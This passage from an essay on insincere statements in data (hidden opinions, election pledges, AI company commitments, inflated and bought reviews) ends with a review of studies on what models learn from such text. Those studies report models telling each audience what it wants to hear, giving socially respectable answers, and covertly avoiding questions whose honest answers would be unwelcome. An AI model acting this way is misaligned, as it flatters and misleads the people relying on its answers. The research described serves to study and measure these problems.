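People in a democracy are more likely to face embarrassment than prison for an unpopular opinion, but embarrassment can still affect what they say. The economist Luca Braghieri tested this with American college students in an experiment published in 2024. On sensitive social and political questions, the students expressed different attitudes in public than in private. Their public statements were also less informative about their private views, and an audience that didn't fully allow for the social pressure lost even more information. This matches the models of cheap talk with naive listeners. It also suggests that the small gaps in the prejudice surveys, where interviewers usually promised confidentiality, may not carry over to statements that classmates or colleagues will see.

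Other people say nothing. Imagine 100 students, of whom 50 privately support a policy and 50 oppose it. If half of the opponents keep quiet and everyone else speaks honestly, the record contains 50 statements in favour and 25 against, so support appears to be 67 per cent instead of 50. To correct this, the developer has to find out whose views are missing, because the recorded statements are all sincere. Subtracting an average exaggeration would distort them, and looking for a different private preference behind each one would change nothing.

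Silence is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that people who skip a political question may be afraid, but they may also not understand it or have no view. In the Chinese studies they reviewed, people with less education were more likely to skip sensitive questions.

### What people say they would pay

People also overstate how much they would pay for things. The direct evidence comes from experiments on hypothetical bias, in which some participants say what they would pay for something and others actually pay. The economists John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 such studies in 2001 and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues looked at 28 studies that had used the same procedure for real and imaginary payments, and found that the median ratio of stated to actual value was only 1.35.

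Averages and medians can differ this much because a few studies found very large exaggeration. Suppose five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8. The median is 1.35, but the average is 2.65. If a developer divided every stated value by 2.65, four of the five results would be too low, and proportionally further from the truth than if left alone. Dividing by 1.35 would improve the two highest results, correct the middle one exactly and overcorrect the other two slightly.

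These gaps may have causes other than social pressure. Someone may overstate what she would pay because she wants to seem generous, but she may also do so because she forgets her other expenses when she won't actually be billed.

One proposed remedy is to warn people. In 1999, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor read participants a script that explained hypothetical bias and asked them to answer as if they would really have to pay. The participants' answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who did pay. When List tried a similar warning in auctions of sports cards in 2001, it worked for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers. People who already know what a card is worth to them may have less reason to reconsider after a warning.

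Researchers give this warning to respondents in these surveys. Economists call it a "cheap talk script", which is confusing because it has little to do with cheap talk in game theory.

A developer could add a similar warning to the instructions for raters. It might help raters who had not noticed that confident answers look better than they are. It would not remove the reason some raters have to conceal the truth, which is to please an employer. That would take secrecy or different incentives.

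### When a correction removes more error than it adds

Suppose people overstate their support for something by μ percentage points on average, and a developer estimates that average with a standard error of s. Subtracting the estimate from the average stated support removes μ² from the expected squared error, but adds s² because the estimate may be wrong. The correction helps only if μ is larger than s.

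Blair and colleagues estimate an average gap of 14 points in support for authoritarian regimes, with a standard error of 3. If 14 is about right, subtracting it removes about 200 from the expected squared error and adds 9 because the estimate is uncertain. For religious prejudice, they estimate a gap of 1 point, also with a standard error of 3. Correcting for it would remove about 1 and add 9, so a developer would do better to accept those answers as they are.

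Subtracting the average gap between public and private support for authoritarian regimes can still leave a large error, because the gap varies between surveys with a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. In a country nobody has studied, the subtraction cuts the typical error only from about 20 points to about 14. A new list experiment in that country could do better, but only if the researchers also test names that nobody has a reason to praise. In Russia in 2021, a correction based on the list alone would have removed more than 20 points of support for Putin, but the results for Brezhnev suggest that most or all of those points should have stayed.

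The case for correcting an individual's statement is weaker still. Nicholson and Huang estimate that about 85 per cent of the people who said they trusted China's central government really did. A system that treated any one of those statements as insincere would usually be wrong, even though many dissenters had hidden their views.

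## Whether campaign promises, public commitments and reviews match conduct

A statement that hides what someone privately thinks can still show what she will do. If the candidate votes for the rent cap because she promised to, someone forecasting her vote doesn't need to know that she was privately at 5. Similarly, a kettle review is useful if it matches what happened when the reviewer used the kettle, whatever she hoped to gain by writing it. Researchers can check statements like these against laws, company documents and confidential answers, so they are easier to test than hidden opinions.

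### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in Canada, the United States and ten European countries. It found that parties that went on to govern at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges. Even so, voters tend to expect broken promises. In 31 of the 33 countries covered by an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises.

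The researchers read party manifestos and picked out each commitment to a specific, testable action or outcome, so "We support fair treatment for all" did not count. They then used laws, budgets and other records to decide whether each pledge had come true fully, partially or not at all. In reliability tests, pairs of researchers agreed on 93 per cent of these verdicts, but on only 74 per cent of the decisions about which statements were pledges.

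The type of government made a large difference. The figures below come from a 2016 draft by Thomson and colleagues, which covered slightly fewer pledges.

| Governing parties | Pledges | At least partly fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| UK, one party with a majority | 575 | 86% |
| Sweden, one party without a majority | 129 | 87% |
| Sweden, majority coalition | 135 | 68% |
| All 12 countries | 8,547 | 59% |

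After allowing for economic growth, the government's time in office and other influences, the odds that a party fulfilled a pledge were about a third as high in a majority coalition as in a single-party majority government. A pledge with an 80 per cent chance of being fulfilled under the single party would have about a 58 per cent chance under the coalition. Parties that governed alone did not seem less likely to fulfil their pledges when they lacked a parliamentary majority.

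A manifesto addresses voters, the party's own factions, and other parties it may have to bargain with. Voters punish governing parties that break their promises, as Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson (2024) note in *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization*. Even so, parties have reasons to promise more than they can deliver. Thomson and colleagues point out that an unlikely pledge gives a party something to concede in negotiations and shows its commitment to key supporters. Republican platforms in the United States regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, although passing it would have required the presidency and unrealistically large majorities.

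### Broken promises and insincere ones

The Republicans who wrote those platforms may well have wanted the amendment. A promise can go unfulfilled because the speaker never meant it, or because events or other people prevented it. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, mention a British prime minister who vowed to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", then faced EU free-movement rules, domestic demand for migrant labour and global shocks. Parties in Quebec keep a smaller share of their pledges than Canada's federal parties do. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* attributes this mainly to the powers and money the province shares with the federal government, so the gap is not evidence that Quebec's politicians are less sincere.

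Promises also come true without any help from the party that made them. In Germany, 45 per cent of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, although those parties held no executive power. Some were the same as the governing parties' pledges, and others were for things any government would have done. Across all the countries, 89 per cent of governing parties' promises to leave something unchanged were at least partly fulfilled.

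A party's fulfilment rate is a poor measure of how sincere its pledges are. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of every 100 pledges are sincere both for a party governing alone and for a coalition party. The party governing alone keeps 90 per cent of its sincere pledges, and the coalition party keeps 65 per cent. For both, 40 per cent of insincere pledges are fulfilled anyway. Their overall fulfilment rates are then 80 and 60 per cent, although they are equally sincere.

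| Outcome for every 100 pledges | Party governing alone | Coalition party |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and kept | 72 | 52 |
| Insincere but kept | 8 | 8 |
| Sincere but broken | 8 | 28 |
| Insincere and broken | 12 | 12 |

The two parties are equally sincere, but the party governing alone keeps 80 pledges and the coalition party keeps 60. If the party governing alone breaks a pledge, the chance that it never meant to keep it is 60 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the coalition party. A developer who treated the coalition party's broken pledges as lies would therefore usually be wrong.

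More direct evidence about motives comes from parties that had never governed, whose odds of fulfilling a pledge were roughly half those of incumbents. Thomson and colleagues suggest that rash promises are less risky for newcomers, who may not expect to reach office and have to deliver. However, newcomers may also be worse at judging what is feasible, and the difference was not statistically significant for coalitions alone.

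Fulfilment rates are also a poor guide to exaggeration because they include partial successes. If the candidate's party promises the original rent bill, a 9 on her scale, and passes the amended version, a 6, researchers would probably record the pledge as at least partly fulfilled. The rates therefore give more reason to trust a pledge's direction than its strength. They also describe party manifestos, so they may not apply to one candidate's speech, and they exclude anything too vague to test, which would rule out her 8 but not her promise to vote for the bill.

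According to Thomson and Schneider's book *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, globalisation has made it harder for governing parties to keep their promises, and parties have adapted by making vaguer ones. A vague promise is hard to break, so a learner that judged parties only by their broken promises would rate an evasive party as more honest than one that makes specific promises.

### What AI companies promised the White House

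Companies' voluntary commitments are often vague. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting models' limitations. The companies' audience included customers, the public and a government that might regulate them. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for monitoring compliance.

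In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the items separately and agreed on about 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13.

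The scores on individual items varied even more than the totals.

| Indicator | Companies with sufficient public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Wang and colleagues found that every company published its models' capabilities, which also advertises the product. They found much less evidence of work that customers rarely see, such as protecting model weights. The companies' average score for that was 17 per cent, and 11 of them scored zero.

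A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so companies may have fulfilled others without saying so, and describing security measures in detail could help thieves. In other ways the scoring was generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. The 53 per cent therefore measures documented action rather than the share of promises kept.

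It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed the companies' conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early reflects a company's existing practices more than any change it made afterwards. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores don't cover how the companies have treated later models.

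The researchers recommend that future commitments define success, and they suggest that companies report on their actions, for instance six months after signing. This would make it easier to catch a company that did nothing. It would also help a developer, because a learner has much more to check in a promise to hire an outside auditor by June than in "we will protect model weights."

### Climate commitments that nobody can check

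*Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction between precise and imprecise promises to companies' climate commitments. The study used a language model specialised in climate text to analyse 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. It measured cheap talk by comparing the number of imprecise climate commitments a company made with the number of precise ones. For example, "we are committed to a greener future" would be imprecise, while a promise to halve emissions from delivery vans by 2030 would be precise.

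This is close to what economists call cheap talk, but a precise commitment isn't necessarily more honest than a vague one. A company can name a target and a date without intending to meet them, and a cautious company may stay vague because it doesn't yet know what it can achieve.

Investors are the main audience for annual reports, so companies that want to attract them have a reason to suggest more climate action than they have planned. PRI, a network of investors, notes that annual reports are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger incentive to be accurate in them than in separate sustainability reports. The legal risk may also make companies vaguer, because a lawyer checking the report would worry more about a target with a deadline than about a general promise of a greener future.

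Pressure from investors seems to help. In an earlier version of the study, Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022) found that climate initiatives in which investors engage directly with companies reduced cheap talk, while voluntary disclosure frameworks remained susceptible to it. Companies publish statements under these frameworks, but investors can also ask what the statements mean and follow up a year later.

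Cheap talk was also associated with higher emissions and greater risk to a company's reputation, according to a summary of *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*. This correlation could arise because heavy polluters have more to hide or because companies with vague plans do less to cut their emissions. The cause may not matter much to a developer. A system guessing which companies are reducing their emissions should treat vague commitments as a reason for doubt, but one that takes statements literally would count them as signs of concern for the climate.

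### How a five-star rating lost its meaning

Unlike promises, reviews describe something that has already happened, so only the reviewer's memory or motives can make them inaccurate. Yet on many marketplaces nearly everyone gets top marks. A preliminary analysis by Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues (2015), *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews*, found that 74 per cent of ratings on Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes, were five stars. Guests may have given high ratings because they enjoyed their stays, but 6 per cent of guests who said they would not recommend the host still gave five stars.

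In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large marketplace where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and design. Over six years, five-star ratings rose from 33 to 85 per cent of the ratings freelancers received. To find out whether the work had improved or employers had lowered their standards, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction.

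In 2013 the platform began asking employers privately whether they would hire the same freelancer again, and told them that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the answer. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4 per cent gave the freelancer four stars or more in public. Hardly any employers gave a good private answer and a poor public rating. The next table combines the public ratings and private answers that Filippas and colleagues report.

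| Public rating | Share of all ratings | Employers who would "probably" or "definitely" not rehire |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.75 stars | 81% | 5% |
| Above 3.75 and up to 4.75 | 11% | 33% |
| 3.75 or lower | 8% | 91% |

About a third of the employers whose ratings fell in the band that includes 4 out of 5 didn't want the freelancer back, even though a 4 is a good score if taken literally. An experienced user of the site would know this, much as listeners used to language inflation discount a politician's 8. The ratings still carried information, because those above 4.75 mostly came from satisfied employers and very low ones from dissatisfied employers. Most of the information was in the few ratings that were below perfect.

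The private answers also helped to show that standards were changing. From mid-2014 the platform collected private scores from 0 to 10. Over the following months these scores fell, while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. To study the longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a program on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become warmer, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in stars. The researchers estimate that more than half of the increase over six years was inflation.

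Employers mostly had nothing to gain by flattering a freelancer, but honest criticism could cause them problems. The site revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so a freelancer couldn't retaliate with a low rating, but could still complain or refuse to help later. Some employers also didn't want to damage a stranger's livelihood. In a survey by the platform, 20 per cent said they had felt pressure to leave more positive feedback.

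This explains why ratings are high, but not why they kept rising. They seem to have risen because each generous rating makes the next honest one more damaging. If a third of freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating does little harm. Once most have five, a four-star rating makes a freelancer look risky, so an employer who thought the work was decent gives five instead. Four-star ratings then become rarer, and employers hesitate to give even a 4.5.

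After collecting the private scores for ten months, the platform began showing them to future employers, in batches so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, although the tone of written comments hardly changed. At that rate, the average would have reached the maximum in about seven years. Employers became less candid despite the anonymity, because they knew that a low score could hurt the freelancer.

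Ratings also rose over time in the other marketplaces the team examined, five in all according to Filippas and colleagues' published version (2022). The researchers expect less inflation where the relationship is less personal, as when people rate products on Amazon or restaurants on Yelp.

### Hiding reviews until both sides have written one

Airbnb hosts and guests review each other, and whoever wrote second could once read the first review before writing. This gave guests a reason to write a kind review first and let hosts retaliate against criticism. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a 2014 experiment in which Airbnb hid both reviews for a randomly chosen group until each side had written one or the deadline had passed.

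People became somewhat more candid. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, report that the share of reviews containing negative text rose by 12 per cent among guests and 17 per cent among hosts. One-star ratings from guests fell by 31 per cent, because guests could no longer answer a host's lukewarm review with a furious one. The old rule had therefore made some reviews too positive and others too negative. The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25 per cent, or about a hundredth of a star, so fear of a bad review in return can explain only a small part of Airbnb's high ratings.

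Guests reviewed their hosts after 69 per cent of stays. In a second experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon for a review to some guests who had gone many days without writing one. The offer raised the number of reviews by 70 per cent and lowered the share of five-star ratings by 8 percentage points. Guests who had not written reviews had evidently been less happy than those who reviewed without payment.

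In Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin explains that reviews written for a coupon were more negative than unpaid ones but less closely related to the quality of the stay, and that guests ended up with worse matches. The team also detected no effect of the simultaneous reveal on market outcomes. A developer who pays for feedback may therefore get more criticism without getting better feedback.

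### Five stars for a refund

Some reviewers praise products in return for a refund instead of reporting their experience. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit people to write five-star reviews. The reviewer buys the product, posts the review and gets the money back through PayPal. About 15 per cent of the products came with an extra payment, averaging about $6. On a typical day the researchers found about 23 groups with roughly 16,000 members each.

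Researchers followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting people to write reviews. In the weeks after recruitment began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Ratings fell back within two to four weeks. Once sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star ratings rose substantially, and these reviews focused on product quality. Buyers seem to have got something worse than they expected, so the purchased reviews worked more like deception than harmless advertising.

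The researchers measured the effect on sales by using a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews on a large scale. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions never received the boost they paid for. Comparing them with other sellers who bought reviews showed that manipulation increased sales.

A fake review is expensive to produce, yet it can easily pay for itself. Let P be the price, λ the share of the price left after production costs, c Amazon's commission and f the combined rate of sales tax and PayPal fees. If the seller pays nothing beyond the refund, one fake review costs P(1 − λ + f + c) and an ordinary sale earns P(λ − c). The review breaks even when it brings in

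$$\frac{1 - \lambda + f + c}{\lambda - c}$$

extra sales. He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25, using a commission of 8 per cent and an f of about 9.5 per cent. If the product costs $15 to make, the fake review costs about $19 and each sale earns $8, so it breaks even after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 sales. In their example the cheaper product is also the worse one, so faking a review is most profitable for the seller whose product least deserves praise.

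These reviews are hard to spot in a dataset. Amazon marks them as verified purchases, and sellers encourage long texts with photos. The products averaged 4.4 stars before the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them, compared with 4.2 for competitors, so a developer couldn't find the reviews by looking for products with a bad reputation. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews for these products, but took over 100 days on average. Someone who collects reviews as they appear will therefore include many that Amazon later deletes, but could catch some by checking again six months later.

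### Whether lying costs make statements more informative

Speakers in all these settings have a reason to make something look better than it is, but some lose much more than others by making a false statement.

| Statement | Main audience | Price of a false statement | Usual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election pledge | Voters, party factions, possible coalition partners | Votes at the next election | Promises more than the party can deliver |
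| Voluntary AI commitment | Government, customers, the public | No formal penalty | Suggests more action than companies document |
| Climate commitment in an annual report | Investors | Legal risk, mainly if the claim is precise | Sounds like a plan without being one |
| Public rating of a freelancer or host | The person rated and future customers | Very little | Upwards |
| Bought product review | Other shoppers | A refund, and a possible ban from the site | Upwards |

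The sources can't be ranked by accuracy because their percentages measure different things. The 59 per cent for governing parties is the share of promises at least partly fulfilled, and the 53 per cent for AI companies is the share of items with public evidence. The six-point gap doesn't show that politicians are more reliable than technology firms. Comparisons within each kind of statement are more informative.

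Some of these findings support the theory that people stay closer to the truth when they have more to lose by lying. Climate commitments were more precise where investors followed up on them, and parties with experience of office kept more of their pledges than parties that may never have expected to govern. But neither comparison was a controlled experiment testing this theory, and both differences have other possible explanations.

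The marketplace evidence suggests that the consequences of honesty matter at least as much as the penalties for lying. Employers were more candid in private, where their criticism hurt no one, even though nobody could punish them for lying there. As in Kuran's model, people speak honestly when honesty burdens them less than pretending does. A platform can usually keep criticism confidential more easily than it can punish flattery.

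Lying also has to be expensive for the people most likely to do it. Fake reviews cost sellers around $20 each, far more than an honest customer spends on writing a real one, but they remain worthwhile because sellers gain more than that from them and because sellers of poor products often pay less. And when only testable statements are penalized, speakers can make vague ones instead. A stricter penalty might then leave voters with fewer but more reliable pledges.

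### How much a developer could trust each source

A developer working with election promises could first separate testable pledges from general enthusiasm, which these studies don't cover. A testable pledge is a reasonable guide to what a party will try to do. To predict what will happen, the system should also account for whether the party will govern alone and whether other parties made the same pledge, since agreement between coalition partners roughly doubled the odds that a pledge was kept. Voters asked how much to discount promises would probably discount them too much, because they are sceptical in general, though Thomson and colleagues note that people are often accurate when asked whether a particular promise was kept.

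Company commitments deserve more weight when they name an action and a date, and more still when someone outside the company can confirm the result. Without such evidence, a developer should treat a voluntary commitment as a record of what the company wanted to be seen promising, though it may still help hold the company to its word.

A review's star rating is meaningful mainly in comparison with other ratings from the same site and period. In the freelancer data, a five-star rating at first placed someone in the top 33 per cent, and later only in the top 85 per cent. Converting stars into ranks within each year would remove the inflation, but it would also remove any real improvement, which may account for up to half of the rise. Written comments changed less than stars did, so a developer could use them to estimate how much of the rise to keep.

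## What a model trained on such statements learns

Developers can rescale star ratings or discount campaign speeches before they train a model, but this corrects only the preferences in the data. A model trained on a candidate's speeches may also learn how she talks, or learn to tell each audience what it wants to hear, and discounting the preferences she states would prevent neither.

### Position, manner and habit

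Suppose a political candidate rates a rent cap 8 out of 10 when speaking to tenants and 2 when speaking to landlords, and three quarters of her recorded speeches are to tenants. A model fine-tuned on the speeches might learn a single position and give everyone the same rating. It might learn only her speaking style and keep whatever opinion it had before. Or it might learn to fit its rating to the listener, as she does.

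If the model tells a tenant that the cap deserves an 8, it may have learned to favour the cap or to tell people what they want to hear. To find out which, a tester has to change who is asking, and then ask about a subject that the speeches never mention, such as a proposed stadium that local builders want and its neighbours oppose. The table shows the ratings each kind of learning would produce if the untuned model rates the cap at 4 and the stadium at 5.

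| What the model learned | Cap, asked by a tenant | Cap, asked by a landlord | Stadium, asked by a builder | Stadium, asked by a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her average position | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only her manner | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| What she tells each group about rents | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A general habit of pleasing listeners | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Only the general habit would affect subjects and audiences that the candidate never dealt with. A developer who tested the model only on rents could miss that habit.

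Training can favour fitting the audience over learning a single position. A model that can't tell who was listening does best by predicting 6.5 every time, with an expected squared error of

$$0.75 \times (8 - 6.5)^2 + 0.25 \times (2 - 6.5)^2 = 6.75$$

If the speeches reveal the audience, for instance by opening with "fellow tenants", the model can predict every rating exactly. Clues about the listener similarly help language models predict words.

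### Training on parliamentary speeches

Chalkidis and Brandl came closest to testing whether fine-tuning teaches a model a position when they trained models on European Parliament speeches. Before training, their chatbot refused to give an opinion on any of the 22 policy statements, so they made its system prompt less restrictive. After training, a model's chosen answer often contradicted its explanation, so they coded its positions by hand from the explanations.

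For the Greens and the far right, the options the models chose and the explanations they gave both agreed closely with the party's official answers. For the left-wing group, only the explanations did, so a model can evidently argue like a party without choosing the same answers. The model trained on the centre-right group deviated from its official answers on both measures, even though that group supplied 25,455 speeches, about four times as many as the Greens. Chalkidis and Brandl suspect this is because the members of such a broad group disagree with one another.

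The fine-tuned models may not have learned all their positions from the speeches. Given only a national party's name and country, the untuned chatbot predicted the party's answers correctly about 70 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 81 per cent for Green parties to 48 per cent for centre-right ones. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the models which party to imitate, while their knowledge of its views came from earlier training. The fine-tuning questions named the subject of each debate but not the listeners, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned to adapt their answers to an audience.

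The evidence that models learn the manner of such statements is clearer. *ParliaBench* fine-tuned five open models on 447,778 speeches from the British parliament, then compared each with its untuned version on 14 measures. Fine-tuning produced statistically significant improvements in 45 of the 70 comparisons. One measure represents a speech's wording and subject as a list of numbers and calculates how closely that list matches the average for the relevant party's real speeches. Four of the five models improved on this measure, and all five improved on a similar one for left-right orientation.

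A speech could score well on *ParliaBench* by sounding like Labour while opposing something Labour supports. All the measures were automatic, with no human readers to check them, and nobody compared the generated speeches with how the parties voted. The results therefore show that models learn to talk like politicians, but not how much of the politicians' opinions they learn.

### Predicting votes from a politician's profile

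A model that had learned what politicians want, and not just how they talk, should be able to predict their votes. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) tested existing models, without further training, on 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. They gave the model a member's profile, including name, country, national party and European group, and speeches from the debate with the speakers' names and parties removed, then had it vote as that member.

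The best model predicted members' votes with a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 means every prediction was right. The score combines the share of each type of vote that the model identifies with how often it is right when it predicts that type. Always guessing "for" scores 0.666, because members voted for these proposals 77 per cent of the time.

Most of the gain from adding profile details to a member's name came from the national party. A smaller model scored 0.681 when given only the name, 0.722 when also given the national party, and 0.728 with the full profile. Kreutner and colleagues also replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite. This lowered the larger model's score only from 0.772 to 0.753, and the simulated votes of centrist members hardly changed. Simulated members of the far left and far right turned against the proposals more often, which suggests that the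 model had learned their positions less well.

The models were least accurate for these outer groups, and the best one almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a real member may abstain when her national party and her European group want different things, because she needs the goodwill of both. A simulated member is under no such pressure. If this explanation is right, the models captured the party line but missed the pressures that make a politician depart from it.

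A model's political answers also depend on the role it is given. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote on American bills as members of Congress, decide cases as Supreme Court justices and answer surveys as voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal answers on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. The researchers argue that a model has no single underlying ideology, but a family of responses that varies with its role and instructions. Their main conclusions broadly held when they dropped the role instructions, so the variation has limits. Still, someone who finds that a fine-tuned model rates the rent cap at 8 should check whether it does so in another role.

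### Models that give the respectable answer

A model may have learned which answers people approve of even if it hasn't learned any particular politician's habits. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found social desirability bias in models' answers to personality questionnaires, according to *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025). The bias was stronger when the context suggested that somebody was judging the model.

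Chapala, Mironov and Deng looked for the same bias in simulated opinion surveys. They had three models answer as 5,441 Americans, each described by traits such as age, race and party, and compared the answers with those of real respondents to a 2020 election survey. Nine of the ten questions had an answer that the researchers classed as socially desirable, such as more government help with health insurance. They measured the gap between how far the models and people leaned towards that answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. On a question with one desirable option, a gap of 0.2 means that the model chose it 20 percentage points more often than people did. The average gap was 0.22 for a small Llama model, 0.12 for a larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

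The researchers then tried remedies that survey companies use on people. A preamble asking for sincerity and promising that nobody would judge the answers did not reliably help either Llama model, and it moved GPT-4.1-mini's answers further from those of the real respondents. Asking in neutral words what "this respondent" would think narrowed the average gap for two models and widened it for the larger Llama. Most of these changes varied too much across questions to be statistically reliable.

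This is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned which answers are respectable but had not learned to give them less often when nobody seems to be judging. The 2024 finding points the other way, because in that case the answers did depend on whether someone seemed to be judging. Political leaning could also explain the gaps. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a model with left-leaning opinions would produce much the same result.

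*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with eleven models in four experiments that used short descriptions of imaginary people. The descriptions differed in several traits at once, such as occupation, nationality and gender. Survey researchers like this method because respondents can't easily see which trait is under study, so they are less tempted to give the socially acceptable answer.

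In one experiment, Germans imagined they were landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property. They rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men. The larger Llama model rated them 0.18 points lower after pretraining alone, but 0.05 points higher after further training to follow instructions. A Mistral model rated them 0.17 points higher after pretraining alone, so later training can't explain every case in which a model rated trans women higher.

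On two other tests, which mention the groups less directly or let the model write freely, the models still showed the usual stereotypes. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger a polite response learned in later training. They did not examine or alter the training to check this, and the pretrained models gave many unusable answers. If they are right, the models have learned something like a rule of manners that applies mainly when a sensitive word appears.

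### When a model's choices differ from its stated values

Researchers have also compared the values that models endorse with the choices those models make. How much the two differ depends heavily on how the researchers ask.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To get a stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values mattered more, for many pairs. To get a revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which one value conflicted with another. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings, then for 16 values without ties

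$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{16(16^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{680}$$

When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 in the next version, where the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and the researchers ignored those answers. By the formula, a value's typical difference in rank fell from nearly six places to between three and four. Apparently, many of the forced answers came from comparisons on which the model had no firm preference.

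Mahajan and colleagues then let models decline to choose in the dilemmas as well. For many models the correlation dropped to around zero or below, because they declined so often that few choices remained to rank. So the same model can look fairly consistent or quite inconsistent depending on when it may abstain. Putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and Claude models became less consistent.

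The dilemmas were hypothetical, so a model's "choice" was only another statement of what it would do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, picked one and answered it. The researchers then estimated how a question's features affected its chance of being picked.

Models strongly avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. Against an otherwise similar question with a low chance of an unwelcome answer, the model would pick it only

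$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{310/400}} \approx 14\%$$

of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model doesn't flatter anyone and just avoids the subject. Every answer it gives could be honest, as with the students who keep quiet about an unpopular opinion. In ordinary use, though, a chatbot can't usually swap the user's question for a more comfortable one, so the avoidance would have to show up in other ways, for example as a vague answer.

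The labels are a weak point because language models also judged which questions had uncomfortable answers, and they disagreed moderately with one another. Models may also have been avoiding something else that such questions have in common.

### Gaps that sincere data could produce

None of these studies varied the sincerity of the training data, so they don't show whether models profess one thing and do another because they learned from people who did the same. A model could also acquire each pattern from sincere statements.

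A model can learn a gap between stated values and choices even when every writer in its training data was sincere and had no such gap. If a thousand essayists sincerely rank honesty above kindness, and a thousand novelists sincerely write scenes in which a good person lies to spare a friend, a model that predicts both kinds of text will put honesty first when someone asks about values and kindness first when someone describes a dilemma. Insincere data can also leave no gap. If a candidate states a position she doesn't hold to please tenants, and votes to match it for the same reason, a model trained on her words and votes will be consistent but wrong about what she privately wants.

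A model could learn to please its audience even from sincere speakers. Tenants' groups invite politicians who support rent caps, and landlords' groups invite those who oppose them. Even if every politician says exactly what they think, speeches to tenants will favour the caps and speeches to landlords will oppose them. The training data would contain opinions that match the audience, just as it would if every speaker were flattering their listeners. Distinguishing sincerity from flattery requires speeches by the same person to different audiences.

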